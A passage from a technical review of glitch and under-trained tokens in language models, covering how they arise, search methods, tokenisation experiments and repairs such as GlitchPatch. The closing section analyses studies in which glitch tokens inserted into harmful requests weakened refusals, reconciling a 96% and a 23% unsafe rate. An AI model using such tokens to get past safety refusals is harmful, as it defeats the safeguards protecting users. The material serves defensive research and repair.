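| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
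| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

A larger vocabulary leaves more room for unused entries, but it does not always mean a higher share of under-trained tokens. Command R+ has a lower share than Llama 2, despite its larger vocabulary. The number also varies between models that share a tokeniser. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as Command R+. A list borrowed from a related model should therefore be tested again.

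For two of these models, the 2% cutoff probably excluded many under-trained tokens. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the candidates tested were under-trained, and in Gemma 2B, 62% were. The failures are unlikely to stop exactly at the cutoff, so the totals for both models are best read as minimums.

Merge leftovers occur in every model family. Llama 2 has the token "gepublic", a piece of the Dutch word "gepubliceerd". A Japanese extension of Mistral's model has a token for Waseda University with the first character missing.

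Unused bytes are another common source of under-trained tokens. UTF-8, the encoding for most text, uses only 243 of the 256 possible byte values, so a tokeniser with an entry for every byte has 13 that valid text never produces. In the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, many of the byte entries for ordinary English characters are also unused, because each of those characters already has its own entry.

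The remaining cases mostly come from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's. A single document can be enough to add such a token to the vocabulary. The tokeniser training data for StarCoder2, a model for programming code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to one document that repeats dummy Latin text to show how long a Java variable name can be. They traced "Ostschwizertütsch" (eastern Swiss German) to another file, which contains solutions to a word game sorted by dialect. Limiting how much any one document can contribute to the merge counts would prevent this.

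Differences in text cleaning have a similar effect. Mistral's vocabulary contains many punctuation strings that end in a carriage return, an invisible character that some systems use to end a line, and these are its main source of under-trained tokens. The Yi model has entries such as "nConsequently", probably because software turned the code for a new line into a letter n. The developers of Command R added more than 1,400 emojis by hand, but the tokeniser cannot produce any of them. Such faults take little effort to find. Land and Bartolo recommend that developers clean text in the same way at every stage, convert the whole vocabulary to text and back, and look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the expensive full run.

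### Searches that start from behaviour

The other approach starts from the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues gave their three tasks (repetition, spelling with hyphens between the characters, and length) to seven models, including GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and a Mistral model. They tested 182,517 entries from vocabularies of 32,000, 50,257 and 100,260 tokens. They gave the models a few worked examples, turned randomness off and ran every experiment five times. A token scores −3 if the model completes all three tasks, and a score of −2 or more makes it a glitch token, so one failure is enough. Li and colleagues attribute their 7,895 glitch tokens to the repetition task in one place and to a failure on any of the three tasks in another, which makes the total hard to compare with other work.

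Testing a whole vocabulary took about six hours per model on average. Li and colleagues shortened the search with a program called GlitchHunter, which relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to lie close together in embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into small clusters, tests a 5% sample from each, and keeps the clusters where the sample contains failures. It repeats this on the remaining tokens until it discards no more clusters. Across eight open models, the search took 73 minutes on average. Of the tokens it returned, 99.44% were glitch tokens by the three-task test, and it found 63.20% of the glitch tokens that a full search had identified.

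The second figure may be unreliable. For comparison, Li and colleagues drew half of the vocabulary at random, which should catch about half of the glitch tokens, but their table gives 39%. They probably counted the total incorrectly. Even on the published figures, GlitchHunter misses more than a third of the glitch tokens.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask for a repetition of token $t$, supply the beginning of the answer, and calculate the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where $t$ should appear:

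$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero if the model puts almost all its probability on one token, and about 6.9 if it spreads it evenly over a thousand. Calculating it for every entry would take as long as testing every entry, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token $t_c$ with embedding $e_{t_c}$, calculates how entropy would change with small changes to that embedding, and applies the result to the 32 nearest tokens:

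$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(t_c) + \nabla_e H(t_c)^{\top}(e_t - e_{t_c})$$

The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose true entropy is highest, and repeats from there. The estimate is a linear approximation, so the search stays among close neighbours. The method needs gradients, and therefore the model's weights.

Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in all three of their prompt templates, because they found that a single prompt often gives accidental failures. With 2,000 tests per model, GlitchMiner's search found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models. Land and Bartolo's simpler ranking by weights found 886, and GlitchHunter found 83. GlitchHunter is designed to return a set of tokens rather than a ranking, which may partly explain its low count. On one Llama model, the ranking by weights was ahead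 of GlitchMiner after the first 1,000 tests. GlitchMiner's lead over the ranking was largest on Llama 2 7B, with 532 tokens against 186.

However, a search for uncertainty can miss tokens that the model gets wrong with confidence. ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when users asked it to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, and a model that is consistently wrong may have very low entropy. Wu and colleagues show that glitch tokens have higher entropy on average in all ten models, but many individual glitch tokens could still have low entropy. *GlitchProber* (2024) instead trains a classifier on the model's internal activity for a sample of tokens, then uses it to screen the rest. The paper reports a time saving of 40% over earlier methods.

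In its fullest form, GlitchQuiz tests every vocabulary entry instead of using shortcuts of this kind. It comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which adds varied prompts to the three tasks that Li and colleagues used. *GlitchPatch*, by the same lead authors, applied the tasks to the full vocabularies of ten models to prepare for a repair method. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it byte for byte, spell out every character in order, or give its exact length. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest rate of glitch tokens, 11.86%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest, 19.50%, although its vocabulary was the smallest.

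### From 556 tokens to 22,026

The 8-billion-parameter Llama models allow the closest comparison of these methods. Land and Bartolo tested Llama 3, and the other two teams tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

| Study | Tokens tested | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | 2,540 with the shortest input embeddings | Under 1% probability in all three repetition prompts | 556 |
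| Wu and colleagues | 2,000 chosen by estimated entropy | Not the most probable token in any of three repetition prompts | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues | All 128,256 | Inexact repetition | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues | All 128,256 | Inexact repetition or wrong spelling | 16,579 |
| Tang and colleagues | All 128,256 | Any error in repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 |

The last figure is forty times the first, and the additional tasks explain only part of the difference. Of Tang and colleagues' 22,026 failures, counting characters accounts for 5,447 and spelling for another 4,846. Without those two tests, 11,733 failures remain, or 9% of the vocabulary.

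The 2% cut limited Land and Bartolo's count to at most the 2,540 tokens they tested, but removing the cut would probably not have raised the count much. In OLMo, testing the whole vocabulary by the same standard increased the total by 9%. A similar increase for Llama 3 would give about 600 tokens. The cut matters far more for Qwen1.5, where most of the candidates failed.

Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from differences in what counts as a failed repetition. Suppose a model gives the target token a 30% chance and some other token 40%. The token fails under Tang and colleagues' rule because the most probable answer is wrong, and it also fails under Wu and colleagues' rule if this happens in every template. It easily passes under Land and Bartolo's rule. Their prompts also make passing easier, because they show many copies of the string first and give the model several attempts.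 When Wu and colleagues applied their own rule to the first 2,000 tokens in Land and Bartolo's ranking, 935 failed, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 of 2,540 under theirs. The two tests used different models, which may account for part of the difference.

Two further differences are hard to quantify. Tang and colleagues include fragments of multi-byte characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out. Tang and colleagues also require an exact match, although models often harmlessly drop the space at the start of a token when they repeat it. Land and Bartolo varied their prompts to allow for this. Even if all of Wu and colleagues' 1,164 tokens also failed the newer repetition test, about one in twelve of the entries outside their 2,000 would have to fail as well. Many of those entries must be common words and fragments, so it would be useful to test how often they fail again when the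 prompt is worded differently.

The larger figure can still be correct as a count of tokens that a model mishandles in at least one simple task, and that count may well matter to a developer whose product copies part numbers or spells names. It does not estimate how much of the vocabulary is under-trained.

A model can misspell a token even when the token is well trained. It receives each token as a single number, without its letters. From millions of sentences it can learn what "hierarchy" means and how the word is used, but it can learn the spelling only from text that reveals the letters, such as spelling lists, hyphenated line breaks and typing errors. In Li and colleagues' tests, models failed on several tokens that are clearly not under-trained. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "hypherarchy", apparently confused by the request for hyphens. One of the Llama 2 models repeated "wurden",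 among the most common verb forms in German, as "werden". GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, and the paper lists this refusal as a glitch, although its own definition excludes refusals on safety grounds.

The frequency of the flagged tokens supports the same conclusion. Averaged over the seven models, they made up between 2% and 3.4% of all tokens in each of three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The tokens flagged for Vicuna, a model derived from Llama, occurred 19 million times in the largest collection. Li and colleagues' figures imply that there were about 1,250 to 1,600 of these tokens, so each occurred more than 10,000 times on average, though a few very common ones may account for most of the total. Filtering a product's inputs with such a list would be impractical. If 2% of tokens are on the list and they occur independently, 87% of 100-token messages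 contain at least one.

Comparing models of different sizes gives even better evidence. Li and colleagues say that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 learned from the same dataset, and the two use the same tokeniser, so every token was equally rare for both. If glitches came mainly from rarity, their lists of glitch tokens should be nearly identical, but they shared only 1,070 tokens, about a third of the tokens that appeared on at least one list. Larger models are also better at handling the letters in any token. In Tang and colleagues' counts for Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model had 6,148 fewer glitch tokens than the 8-billion one, and nearly three quarters of that difference came from tokens that failed only the spelling or length tests.

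Tang and colleagues defend the length test by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the failures seem to depend on the token and not just on a general weakness in counting. That is a fair point, but a token that is long or has repeated letters can be difficult without being rare. Anyone could settle the question by running the three tasks on OLMo's vocabulary and sorting the failures by training count.

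### Closed models and the gpt-oss weights

Calculating either indicator requires the weights. Without them, a tester can still check whether a model copies a given string correctly, but has to choose which strings are worth testing.

Testers can start with the tokeniser, because companies sometimes publish it even when they keep the model private. OpenAI released the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and several open models use it or an extended version. Land and Bartolo took tokens that were under-trained in those open models and asked OpenAI's models to copy them as part of an editing task. All the models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some replaced one string with another and then could not tell the two apart, and others began repeating text. GPT-4o has a new, larger vocabulary with its own problem tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements and a character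 that appeared to make the model end its answer.

Researchers can also find candidates from the vocabulary alone. Merge leftovers are usually long strings contained in longer ones. Land and Bartolo found one such string, "CandidateFaciNum", inside "iCandidateFaciNum" in the Claude 2 vocabulary. Some of the strings they found this way caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokeniser.

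These failures sometimes reveal a model's origins. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with a leak suggesting that the company had built it from a Llama model. Mistral's "large" model failed instead on tokens from the company's own open releases.

The scanning program garak automates the repetition test with a fixed list of strings, including SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and Leilan. These strings are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but a newer tokeniser will usually split them into ordinary fragments that any model can copy. A pass may therefore mean very little, though a failure is still informative. A useful list has to come from the vocabulary of the model under test or of a closely related model.

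OpenAI supplied such a relative in 2025 when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Lennart Finke's post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) uses those weights to infer what the company trained on. The correlation in OLMo makes this reasonable, because that model's embeddings carried information about how often each token had occurred. Land and Bartolo could check OLMo against real counts, but OpenAI has not published any for gpt-oss. An unusual embedding can suggest that a phrase was rare or common in training, but the choice of weight decay and the later stages of training may also affect the embedding.

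Tang and colleagues cite Finke's post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5. The weights of gpt-oss can supply candidate glitch tokens for GPT-5 wherever the two vocabularies overlap, but only a test on GPT-5 can confirm them. Tang and colleagues have weaker evidence for newer closed models. They cite a user's report of endless repetition in GPT-6 and the forum thread about a fault in Claude Opus 5 that had no obvious connection to rare tokens.

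## Experiments that keep the text and change its tokens

A model may fail to copy a string because of its tokens, because the string itself is unusual, or because it belongs to a language the model handles poorly. To separate these explanations, researchers split the same characters into different tokens. Only the tokens change, so if the failure disappears, the original tokens caused it.

Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single glitch token. When a user asks about it, the model describes a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, the model describes an icon library, which is the relevant answer. However, the space changes both the text and the tokens, so this comparison does not show which change made the difference. They then kept the string unchanged but gave the model smaller tokens that spell the same characters, and the model again gave the relevant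 answer.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the set of all possible splits of a text $x$ as

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\,t \in V^{*} : \mathrm{decode}(t) = x\,\}$$

where $V^{*}$ stands for every possible sequence of vocabulary entries. The tokeniser always picks the same member of this set, the canonical tokenisation. A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps, and each gap can be a cut or not, so "lowest" has up to $2^5 = 32$ splits, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. A model that depended only on the text would respond to all of them alike.

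A failure that disappears when the text is split differently is easier to interpret than one that persists. If it persists, the cause may be the text or the new split, since models hardly ever see such splits in training. Even a clear result does not show that the original token was under-trained. A token can also fail because the model has no direct access to its letters, or because the neighbouring token is unfamiliar.

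### Characters cut in half

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied the problem of unfamiliar neighbours. UTF-8 stores an English letter in one byte but the euro sign in three. Many tokenisers merge bytes without regard to where a character ends, so a vocabulary entry can stop after two of the euro sign's three bytes. Such an entry is an incomplete token. It makes sense only if the next token supplies the missing byte. (Models can also leave the character unfinished in their own output. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenisers make this kind of malformed text unavoidable as a possibility.)

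Jang and colleagues suspected that incomplete tokens depend heavily on the tokens next to them and become unreliable next to unfamiliar ones, so they built "improbable bigrams", which pair incomplete tokens in combinations unlike those in ordinary text. Models often hallucinated when given these phrases. When Jang and colleagues tokenised the same phrases differently, the rate of hallucination fell sharply, by 90% in Llama 3.1.

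This is strong evidence about the cause, because the phrases were just as strange under the alternative split. Their strangeness alone can therefore account for only about a tenth of the hallucinations in Llama 3.1. But the 90% reduction is relative. It could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%, and the difference would matter to someone running a product.

Testing tokens one at a time would miss this fault. Land and Bartolo left incomplete tokens out of their repetition test, and several later searches do the same. Including them would not help, because a token may work well with its usual neighbours and fail only with a rare one. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 vocabulary entries, which form about 16.4 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. A tester needs a way to predict which pairs are likely to fail, and the byte structure of incomplete tokens provides one.

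### How well models cope with unusual splits

These experiments work only if models can read splits other than the canonical one. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance three instruction-tuned models keep when the whole prompt is split in an unusual way. It used 20 benchmarks and tested both a random split, finer than the canonical one, and a split into single characters.

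| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures are better than most people would have expected, but they overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On the harder of two sets of science questions, most of which have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% under random splits. It kept about half of its score, but only 28% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

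Zheng and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which this tolerance appears. Models with only pre-training produced garbled text when the prompt was split into single characters. At best, 32% of their words were among the 10,000 most common in English, and one reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. Further experiments on a small Llama model suggested that the important part of this training is separating the user's message from the reply. Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model understand the text but treat it as full of spelling mistakes, and that a pre-trained model continues in the same style while a fine-tuned model answers in its own. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the tolerance depends on the model identifying where the user's message ends.

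An unusual split can even improve accuracy. When the prompt was split into single characters, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at describing code. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, instead of from the left. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected a gain, so the results do not show that finer splits are better in general. Splitting a token into letters can fix a spelling or counting error even if the token was well trained, so a successful fix does not prove that the token was under-trained.

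Models tolerate altered tokenization less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test on six tasks in 27 languages. Llama 3.1 8B lost about 24% of its score when the text was split at random and 41% when it was split into single characters. Qwen3 8B lost 11% and 16%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 10% and 21%. Scores in English held up comparatively well, but Llama's scores in German, French and Portuguese fell substantially as the splits became finer. All three are common languages, so plenty of training text is evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

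Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages with higher fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. They excluded nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, from their main results because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, leaving hardly any alternatives to test. The averages therefore describe languages that the tokeniser handles reasonably well. Further training on varied splits reduced the losses, and doing this with English text alone also helped in other languages.

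In experiments on glitch tokens, replacing the token with a different split of the same text therefore usually lowers the model's performance slightly. If the failure disappears anyway, that is stronger evidence that the original token caused it, at least in English. In a language where the model handles unusual splits badly, a failure that persists is only weak evidence about the original token.

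### Deleting the rules that build glitch tokens

Since models can read other splits, a developer could try to repair a glitch token by keeping it from the model. The most direct way is to delete the merge rule that creates the token, so that the tokeniser produces its two parts instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. They deleted the last merge of every glitch token at once, split the whole vocabulary again under the remaining rules, and repeated their three tests (repetition, spelling and length). The counts of fixed and broken tokens below are calculated from the percentages they report.

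| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,026 | 29,451 |
| Of these, fixed | 8,110 (36.82%) | 11,995 (40.73%) |
| Normal tokens before | 106,230 | 218,869 |
| Of these, broken | 10,336 (9.73%) | 14,183 (6.48%) |
| Failures afterwards | 24,252 | 31,639 |
| Failures as a share of the vocabulary | 17.17% → 18.91% | 11.86% → 12.74% |

For Llama, the total is 22,026 − 8,110 + 10,336 = 24,252 failures among 128,256 entries, or 18.91%. Deletion fixed more than a third of the glitch tokens and broke fewer than a tenth of the normal ones, but total failures rose because there are nearly five times as many normal tokens. The total would have fallen only if deletion had broken fewer than 7.6% of the normal tokens.

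Removing the merge rule for a glitch token can break normal tokens, because the tokeniser builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, probably a merge leftover, but the tokeniser needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule that builds "rastructure", the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails a test that it used to pass. The same problem would arise in the toy corpus of Sennrich and colleagues, where deleting the merge that creates the useless entry "ne" would leave "newest" in four pieces.

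Tang and colleagues also deleted the merges one and two levels further down. Llama's fix rate went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then 37.84%, while Qwen's went from 40.73% to 44.23% and then 38.61%. In both models, the damage to normal tokens grew with each further level. No single depth was best for both models, which suggests that the right replacement must be found separately for each token.

### A replacement for each token

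Their repair method, GlitchPatch, does not change the merge rules. After the tokeniser runs, a lookup table replaces each listed glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same bytes. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token because only "rastructure" is on the list.

The hard part is preparing the table. For every glitch token, the program considers the ways to spell it with normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary, not just the pieces from which the tokeniser built it. It ranks these candidates by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail a few short tests. The best eight go on to a fuller evaluation, in which a candidate must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. It then receives a score from twelve further prompts:

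$$U = \frac{N_{\mathrm{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{reg}}}{m_{+}} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{fix}}$ is the number of prompts that failed with the original token and now succeed, $N_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is the number that succeeded and now fail, $m_{+}$ is the number that succeeded originally, and $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens, at most eight. Suppose the original token succeeds on six of the twelve prompts. A candidate that adds two tokens, fixes four prompts and breaks none scores 0.328. If it instead breaks one, it scores −0.005. The program takes the candidate with the highest score, if that score is above 0.05, and adds it to the table only if it also passes four new prompts.

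Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens (range 80.50% to 91.04%). The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token broke, but the design guarantees this because a prompt without a listed token reaches the model unchanged.

A more informative test checks whether a replacement affects how the model processes the words around it. Tang and colleagues put repaired tokens into 1,500 sentences across three models and asked the models about the other words in each sentence. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so there was no real difference in accuracy.

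Splitting each glitch token into single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, fixed 48 to 54% of the failures in three models, while GlitchPatch's search fixed 85 to 89% in the same models. When GlitchPatch ignored how pairs of neighbouring pieces behave together, its fix rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%, although every piece had passed all three tests on its own. This is a milder form of the problem that Jang and colleagues found with incomplete tokens.

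Some of the 85% may reflect how Tang and colleagues chose the tokens. They listed a token if the model failed a single prompt for any one task, and a borderline token might pass after almost any change. The search also tries up to eight candidates per token, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance, although the separate sets of prompts guard against this.

Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence of practical value. Tang and colleagues used 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in three kinds of task, whether or not GlitchPatch had repaired the tokens.

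| Task | Correct before | Correct with GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Exact copy of a whole sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Code with the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The gains are large, but about a third of the answers are still wrong. Without scores for normal tokens on the same tasks, it is hard to tell how many of those errors come from glitch tokens rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

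Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in ordinary prose. Those tokens were identical with and without the repair, but the repair reduced the models' prediction error on them by 3.8% on average. This small effect shows that a glitch token also impairs the model's predictions of the text that follows.

### Repairs inside the model

Other methods keep the glitch token and change how the model processes it. *GlitchProber* first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model and identifies two groups of neurons: those active for more than 99% of the tokens and those active for none. When a glitch token appears, it adds a fixed amount to the activity of the first group and divides the activity of the second to reduce it. It does this only in later layers, such as 19 to 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, where normal and glitch tokens differ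 most. Changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

GlitchEdit, from the same lead authors as GlitchPatch, changes the glitch token's embedding directly. It mixes the embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions, and keeps a change only if the model's behaviour improves. The edit doesn't change how the model runs afterwards, so it adds no delay.

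Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, leave the original weights in place and train a small add-on for some of the later layers. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices, $r$ sets their size and $\alpha$ their strength. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. The add-on increases the number of parameters by less than 0.1%. Fan and colleagues train it on glitch tokens paired with correct answers. The gate matters because training the whole model on the same examples did harm, reducing the average score on a set of school mathematics problems from 31.4% to 25.5%.

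Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same ten models and the same lists of glitch tokens.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Average preparation | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity of selected neurons | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | A gated add-on | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | About 1% |
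| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | Under 0.1% |

The counts of broken tokens are totals for about 1.58 million normal tokens, so even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000. GlitchPatch's advantage in breaking none is therefore small in practice, and the differences in fix rate matter far more. GlitchPatch also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens.

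The delays depend heavily on the implementation. Fan and colleagues measured 66.3 tokens per second for an unmodified Llama 2 model, 62.8 with GlitchCleaner and 11.8 with a simple version of GlitchProber, a far greater slowdown than the 9.2% in the table.

### Why the published fix rates differ

Both of the older methods did much better in the papers that introduced them.

| Repair | Its own paper | Re-test, failure on any task | Re-test, failure on repetition |
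|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% | 22.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% | 68.3% |

The papers define a glitch differently, but this does not explain the difference in their figures. The original figures are for tokens that the model failed to repeat, whereas Tang and colleagues also count failures in spelling and length. When Tang and colleagues scored only the tokens that failed repetition, both older methods did slightly worse.

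The models differ too. The original averages come from the same five models, including Llama 2 7B and the first Mistral 7B, while the re-test used ten mostly newer ones. GlitchProber's fix rate varied within its own paper from 37.60% on Mistral to 62.58% on Llama 2, and its settings need adjusting for each model, so it may have transferred badly. The choice of models cannot fully explain GlitchCleaner's lower re-test results, because Fan and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and reported a fix rate of 95.09%, against 68.07% for the same model in the re-test.

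Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of tokens and prompts. Fan and colleagues removed tokens that do not decode to valid text, while Tang and colleagues kept fragments of characters, which are probably harder to repair. Fan and colleagues also trained and tested the add-on with the same tokens and the same prompt. Reusing the tokens is reasonable, since the purpose is to repair a known list. Reusing the prompt is a more serious weakness, because the add-on may have learned to answer that one question and not to handle the tokens in general.

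Even for a single model, the number of glitch tokens varies between studies. For Llama 2 7B, *GlitchProber* counted 6,425 tokens that failed repetition, and Fan and colleagues counted 4,743. Many supposed glitch tokens are evidently borderline cases, because Fan and colleagues had filtered out only 229 entries, so at least 1,453 tokens that failed in *GlitchProber* passed in their study. Their prompt supplied the beginning of the answer, which may have helped the model repeat these tokens.

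Fan and colleagues' claim to improve on GlitchProber by more than 30 percentage points is weaker than it appears for a similar reason. They took GlitchProber's percentages from its own paper instead of running it on their list, then multiplied those percentages by their new counts to get the numbers of repaired tokens they report for it.

The re-test is a better comparison because it used the same tokens for every method. But the team that ran it also developed the winning method and had to adapt the competing ones to new models. The ranking is fairly credible because it stayed the same whichever tasks the team counted. The exact margins and GlitchPatch's 85.10% will remain less certain until another team repeats the test.

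### What these repairs cannot reach

All of these methods require control over the model's input numbers or its internal workings. Tang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and the GlitchProber team tested their repairs only on models with open weights. A company could use GlitchPatch on its own closed model, but a customer who can only send text could not.

The repairs also depend on a list of known glitch tokens. GlitchPatch passes any other token through unchanged, and it does not handle glitch tokens that the model produces in an answer. Some known glitch tokens have no usable replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens were single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens could spell. A table of single tokens also cannot cover improbable bigrams, whose tokens fail only beside certain neighbours.

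The GlitchPatch table goes out of date when the tokeniser or the weights change, including through fine-tuning. Rebuilding it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight data-centre GPUs for the models in the study. That is little compute for a developer who releases a new version every few months, but someone has to find the new model's glitch tokens first, and a replacement that worked in the old version may fail in the new one.

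## Attack experiments with under-trained tokens

A token that makes a model misspell a word or change the subject is a reliability problem. It becomes a security problem if it makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The two are easy to confuse, because a malfunctioning model can produce offensive text that nobody asked for. Li and colleagues reported an abusive reply to a single glitch token, and found that replies to glitch tokens averaged about 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens. Neither finding involved a harmful request, so neither shows that glitch tokens make the model less likely to refuse one.

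The claim that under-trained tokens expose a larger attack surface than other tokens dates back to at least 2024. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), Lin, Brown and colleagues credit *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, by Geiping and colleagues, with showing this. An attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can exploit, so the claim covers more than refusals. Two experiments from 2026 measured unsafe answers directly, with very different results.

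### Unsafe answers before and after repair

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (August 2026), Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens readily bypass safety mechanisms. The unsafe rate averaged 96.36% across the models they evaluated, and fell to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens with GlitchEdit, which changes a token's embedding. They also found that the tokens caused unsafe behaviour across model families and tokenisers, in commercial systems, and in content-moderation systems. They disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though disclosure does not independently confirm the results.

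*GlitchPatch* contains a second test, and five of its six authors also worked on the first. For each of three open models, Tang and colleagues prepared 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token drawn at random from all those they had detected in that model. The models answered with randomness off and a limit of 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, judged the answers and agreed with two human raters on 93 of 100 chosen at random.

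The unsafe rate was 30.9% for Mistral 7B, 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, averaging 23.4%. When GlitchPatch replaced the glitch tokens with others that spell the same text, the rates fell to 9.2%, 4.9% and 4.1%, averaging 6.1%. With 1,000 requests per model, these drops are far too large to be chance. Tang and colleagues say the test reproduces the earlier findings. It reproduces the direction of the effect, but the earlier unsafe rate was four times as high.

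### How one study could find 96% and the other 23%

More tries per request could produce a gap of this size. If each glitch token had an independent 23.4% chance of drawing an unsafe answer, an attacker who tried thirteen tokens on every request would succeed at least once on 97% of requests. A judge that counted more answers as unsafe could also raise the rate, but to raise it from 23.4% to 96.36% by itself, it would have to flag about 95% of the answers that GPT-5.6-Terra judged safe.

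Any explanation also has to fit the results after repair. The GlitchPatch test included GlitchEdit for comparison, and GlitchEdit reduced the unsafe rate there to 8.8%. In the first study, the rate after repair was only 2.87%, about a third as high, even though the rate before repair was four times as high. Extra tries cannot explain this, because they would raise the rates both before and after repair. Thirteen independent tries at 8.8% each would give a rate of about 70% after repair.

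A keyword judge, which only looks for refusal phrases, would fit these figures better. A confused reply may contain no such phrase, while the same model may refuse clearly after repair, so this judge would raise the unsafe rate before repair much more than the rate after it. But GlitchEdit would still have had to work on nearly every token in the first study, and in the later comparison it left about 40% of the three models' glitch tokens unrepaired. If the first study had used a similar random sample, and the unrepaired tokens had stayed 96% unsafe, the rate after repair would have been about 39%.

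The most likely explanation is therefore a difference in the tokens, or in how closely the team tuned the repair to them. Tokens with an unusually strong effect that respond well to repair would produce a high unsafe rate before the repair and a low one after it. Differences between the models may also have contributed, since the unsafe rate varied from 17.3% to 30.9% within the GlitchPatch test alone. This explanation is inferred from the averages, and re-testing the same tokens on the same models could prove it wrong.

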